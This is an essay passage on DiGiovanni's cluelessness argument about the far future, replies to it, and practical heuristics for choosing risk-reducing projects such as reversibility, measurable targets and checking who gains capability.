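When companies replaced poisonous refrigerants with CFCs, nobody had considered that CFCs might damage the ozone layer. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) calls this problem unawareness and argues that it is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A gambler knows the six ways a die can land, but someone trying to improve the whole future can't even list the important possibilities. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times should suspend judgement about which strategies are best.

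DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a later summary, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. To prefer one act on these impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If they understand the consequences too vaguely, they have no such reason.
3. Their understanding of any two acts is in fact that vague.

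He points to a history of discoveries that reversed people's opinion of a strategy, and expects more such discoveries. He also doesn't think that examining known possibilities more closely solves the problem. Someone can divide "AI takes over" into more detailed scenarios, but each will still cover futures of very different value.

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to value systems that count very distant consequences. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to care about those near them.

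### Replies to cluelessness

The simplest reply is to make a best guess and act on it. Greaves thinks this may turn out to be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) addresses their objections. According to DiGiovanni, Lewis argues that people who use precise estimates make better decisions in practice, and that their intuitions only need to be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about the whole future are better than chance. Forecasters can show that they are good at predicting next year's elections because the results come in, but nobody has a comparable record for the next thousand years.

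If new information could easily change an estimate, research may be more valuable than acting straight away. In the earlier example, acting on a probability of 0.55 is worth 0.1 point. Finding out first whether the development would go well, and dropping it if not, would gain 0.55 point on average. Even at a probability of 0.4, finding out first would be worth 0.4 point. These figures assume that research can settle the question, which it often can't for rare catastrophes.

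Others argue that unknown effects should count as zero because there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. DiGiovanni replies that this assumption fails as soon as someone discovers a new effect, because the discovery should change their expectations about the effects still undiscovered. This is only partly convincing, since people can reasonably treat a coin as fair until they have seen it land heads nine times out of ten. But several surprises of the same kind should change their expectations. If several useful chemicals have turned out to damage the environment, for example, people should be suspicious of the next one.

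Greaves herself points out that everyday life is full of complex cluelessness. Governments have good arguments on both sides when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, and so do students when they choose a degree. Most people learn to live with this, and would think something was wrong with anyone it paralysed. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make ordinary decisions with incomplete knowledge. He says this stops being true when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, as he thinks it clearly does for people trying to benefit everyone in the universe. The difference between these cases is real, but it is one of degree. A government deciding on a tax can look at earlier taxes, but one deciding how to prevent the first engineered pandemic has much less evidence to use.

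Some replies defend consequentialism and may be right, but they wouldn't help a funder choose between two proposals. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay with the same title as Lenman's, adds that consequences could matter even if nobody could track them.

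A more practical reply, which philosophers call bracketing, is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and judge an act by the rest. DiGiovanni notes that this would arguably lead people to focus on nearer-term problems. An early outbreak detector would still seem worthwhile because it protects people now alive, but there would be little reason to pursue a project whose only benefit was a slightly better civilisation in a million years.

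Philosophers are far from agreeing on an answer. In August 2026, an EA Forum competition for critiques of cluelessness attracted 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first place (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had all argued for taking cluelessness seriously. They found the winning essays promising, but did not significantly change their minds or award the largest prize, of up to $50,000.

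The most useful response for differential progress is probably to aim at something narrower than the good of the whole universe. Someone who wants to prevent a pandemic from killing billions of people in the next thirty years can study how diseases spread and which defences have worked before. They may still be surprised, but they have enough evidence to prefer some choices over others. But people who adopt this narrower aim because they can't predict the distant future can't then justify an expensive project by multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by trillions of future lives.

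### Judge the action, not the category

Tomasik recommends looking at a particular activity in detail instead of labelling it "technology" or "social science". Education in general, for example, speeds up both technology and wisdom, but a course that teaches engineers some philosophy might speed up wisdom more. He would keep the labels for broad policy questions, such as whether a government should fund more engineering degrees.

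This rule assumes that more detail leads to better judgement. More detail may not help if the analyst wants the project to succeed, because almost any project has some encouraging details. Looking closely at one project can also hide effects common to the whole category. A laboratory may work only on defences, but the scientists it trains can later use their skills for other purposes. Nielsen wants people from varied backgrounds to evaluate projects independently and to repeat the evaluation regularly. That should catch some wishful thinking, though not a mistake that all the evaluators share.

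### Prefer a clear sign

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has suggested that a project is probably not a top priority if nobody can tell whether it helps or harms, because people could instead look for something they are confident is good. But he added that a project with only a 55 per cent chance of doing good might do enough good to be worth the gamble.

The objection is strong when the probability is reliable. Suppose a safer project has a 99 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 point and a 1 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected value is 0.0098 point, about a tenth of the gamble's at 55 per cent. But if the gamble's chance of success could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, Wiblin's rule is more attractive. The maximality rule wouldn't rank the two projects, so choosing the safer one would be a matter of caution.

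The rule assumes that some projects clearly raise or lower risk and that people can recognise them. A project's effect may seem clear only because nobody has looked for problems. Many people would have called a missile shield purely defensive until they considered how the other side might react.

### Aim at something measurable

Although nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, people can measure how long it takes to detect an outbreak or how many laboratories check their customers' identities. If cases of a disease double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days sooner means finding it at a quarter of the size. Ordinary outbreaks happen often enough for public health officials to see whether a new system works without waiting for a catastrophe.

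This assumes that improving the measurement also lowers the risk, but an attacker might design a germ to evade the system that works well against influenza. People may also choose a target because it is easy to count. For example, the number of countries that have signed a treaty is public, but it shows little about what their governments do in secret. DiGiovanni similarly argues that people need some reason to believe that following a rule of thumb leads to better consequences.

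### Take steps that can be undone

Being able to stop can make an uncertain project worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that a development lowers the risk by one point if it goes well and raises it by one point if it goes badly, but now people always notice a mistake early and stop after a tenth of the harm. If the chance of success is 0.4, the expected reduction in risk is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.34 point. If the chance is 0.6, the expected reduction is 0.56 point. The whole range is now positive, so going ahead is the better choice even under the maximality rule.

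The case for trying a project despite uncertainty depends on people noticing a mistake and being willing to stop. If the project has a 40 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile only if people have more than about a 37 per cent chance of stopping a failure in time. That seems achievable for a new rule on laboratory safety, because inspectors can see whether scientists obey it and whether accidents are becoming rarer. It is much less likely for a new world authority, which might prevent anyone from abolishing it.

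Some steps that look reversible aren't. A scientist can withdraw a paper on making a virus more infectious, but readers will keep their copies. Waiting can be irreversible too, if a rival builds a weapon or an industry becomes powerful enough to block regulation. DiGiovanni mentions one possible strategy, saving money until the situation is clearer, but this only helps if good opportunities remain then.

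### Check who gains capability

Following Aird and Shovelain's framework of benevolence, intelligence and power, one can also ask who will be able to do more because of a development, and what they want. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom applied a version of this check to technology that helps attack and defence equally. He considered such technology neutral unless "countries we identify as responsible" develop it, in which case it gives them an advantage over potential enemies.

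That advice assumes people can identify responsible countries, and that those countries will stay responsible and keep control of the technology. Sometimes one company does control an important technology for years. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen heard from people in the industry that the machines would be surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks competitors might need well over a decade to do it. It would be harder to keep control of software or the instructions for making a germ, which could spread in an afternoon.

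Every government also tends to consider itself responsible. If the United States and China each build a technology because they trust themselves with it, they will both have followed Bostrom's advice but may be in more danger as a result. Defences that work better when everyone has them are less likely to cause this problem. If China gets better at detecting new diseases, Americans are safer too, because Chinese doctors may stop an outbreak before it reaches the United States.
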